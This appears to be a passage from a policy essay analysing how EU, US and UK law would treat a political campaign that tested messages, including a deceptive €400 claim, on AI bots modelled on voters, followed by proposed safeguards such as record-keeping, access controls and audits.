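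The political advertising regulation defines political advertising to include preparing a message as well as publishing it, and covers work done in-house. The civil liberties group Liberties (2025) read the Commission's draft guidance to mean that a party's unpaid posts still count as political advertising, although some obligations may differ. However, the duties to label advertisements and keep records fall on businesses that provide advertising services, and a campaign that writes, tests and publishes a post itself may not involve any such business.

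The answer could change if the campaign hired a company to run the test, because that company might count as helping to prepare a political advertisement. It would then have to keep a record of its services and fees for seven years, and journalists, vetted researchers and rival candidates could request this information. But the regulation exempts "purely ancillary services", and it isn't clear whether a simulated test is one. The required records also don't include the 199 rejected drafts or their scores.

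The AI Act's high-risk category probably doesn't cover the test because voters never see the bots' reactions. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission also excludes tools that draft slogans for a party to review and publish. The Act's ban on manipulation might apply, since the €400 claim is deceptive. But the campaign could argue that the AI only ranked the drafts and that its own staff deceived the voters. A regulator would also have to show that the false claim was likely to cause significant harm.

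If a language model wrote the post, other duties apply. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, while older ones have until 2 December 2026. The campaign would have to disclose that a text on a matter of public interest was AI-written, unless a person had reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility for it. Neither duty would require anyone to tell voters that the campaign had tested the message on bots modelled on their neighbours.

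Even if the campaign publishes the post without targeting, a platform such as X would predict who is likely to react and show it to those people. The campaign could therefore use one set of predictions to choose the message while the platform uses another to choose the audience, without the campaign buying a targeted advertisement. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude general recommender systems from the high-risk category, even though these systems can influence political opinions.

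### The United States and the United Kingdom

The same campaign would face fewer restrictions in the United States, where privacy law comes largely from the states. California's main privacy law applies to certain businesses, not to most political campaigns, and excludes information people have made public themselves. Federal rules on who must be named in online political advertisements cover only paid ones, so they wouldn't apply to the unpaid post. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including many false statements. Some states restrict deceptive AI-generated election material, but these laws mostly concern fake images, audio and video, not how a campaign chose its wording.

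The United Kingdom has kept a version of the GDPR, but it allows registered political parties to process data about people's political opinions for campaigning without their consent, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress. It is stricter than the EU in requiring parties, candidates and registered campaigners to state who is behind their digital election material even if they didn't pay to promote it. This rule, in force since November 2023, doesn't require them to disclose how they selected a message.

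### Proposed safeguards

The European Partnership for Democracy recommends closing part of the gap in the AI Act by treating systems that analyse voters as high-risk if their output feeds directly into messages or targeting aimed at voters. The test would then depend on how a campaign uses the predictions, not on whether voters see them. But nearly all campaign research eventually influences what a campaign says, so a broad version of the rule could put ordinary poll analysis in the same category as a simulation of 5,000 named residents. Limiting the rule to systems that model individual people would avoid much of this problem but would leave out persona clusters.

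Access controls could protect the people whom bots imitate. A developer could keep bots that imitate individuals on its own server, approve each user's purpose and log every question. This would do little to stop a propagandist, who can collect public posts and train a bot without asking anyone, so the controls could mainly slow down honest researchers. They are much easier to justify when a bot was trained on private messages or a platform's records of what users were shown, because outsiders can't easily build a substitute.

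A law could also require campaigns to keep their drafts and scores, and let a regulator inspect them after a complaint. In the Route 9 case, a regulator could learn from those records that the campaign had also tested the true figure of €40 and rejected it because the false one scored higher with the bots. This may be more useful than requiring campaigns to disclose that they tested a message on a simulated audience and where the data came from. A regulator would struggle to detect a test run on a private computer, and testing an honest message on bots doesn't deceive anyone. Campaigns have also long used polls and focus groups without announcing it.

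Outside auditors could check a developer's claims about itself. The DSA already requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits every year, but a campaign or small company with its own bots has no such duty. It is also hard to decide what auditors should measure. High predicted engagement isn't evidence of manipulation, and testing whether a message manipulates people could mean exposing some of them to it. An audit that measured the wrong thing might reassure the public about a harmful system. Auditors could more reliably check how a developer handles data, such as whether it deletes records on request or whether its bots repeat users' posts word for word.
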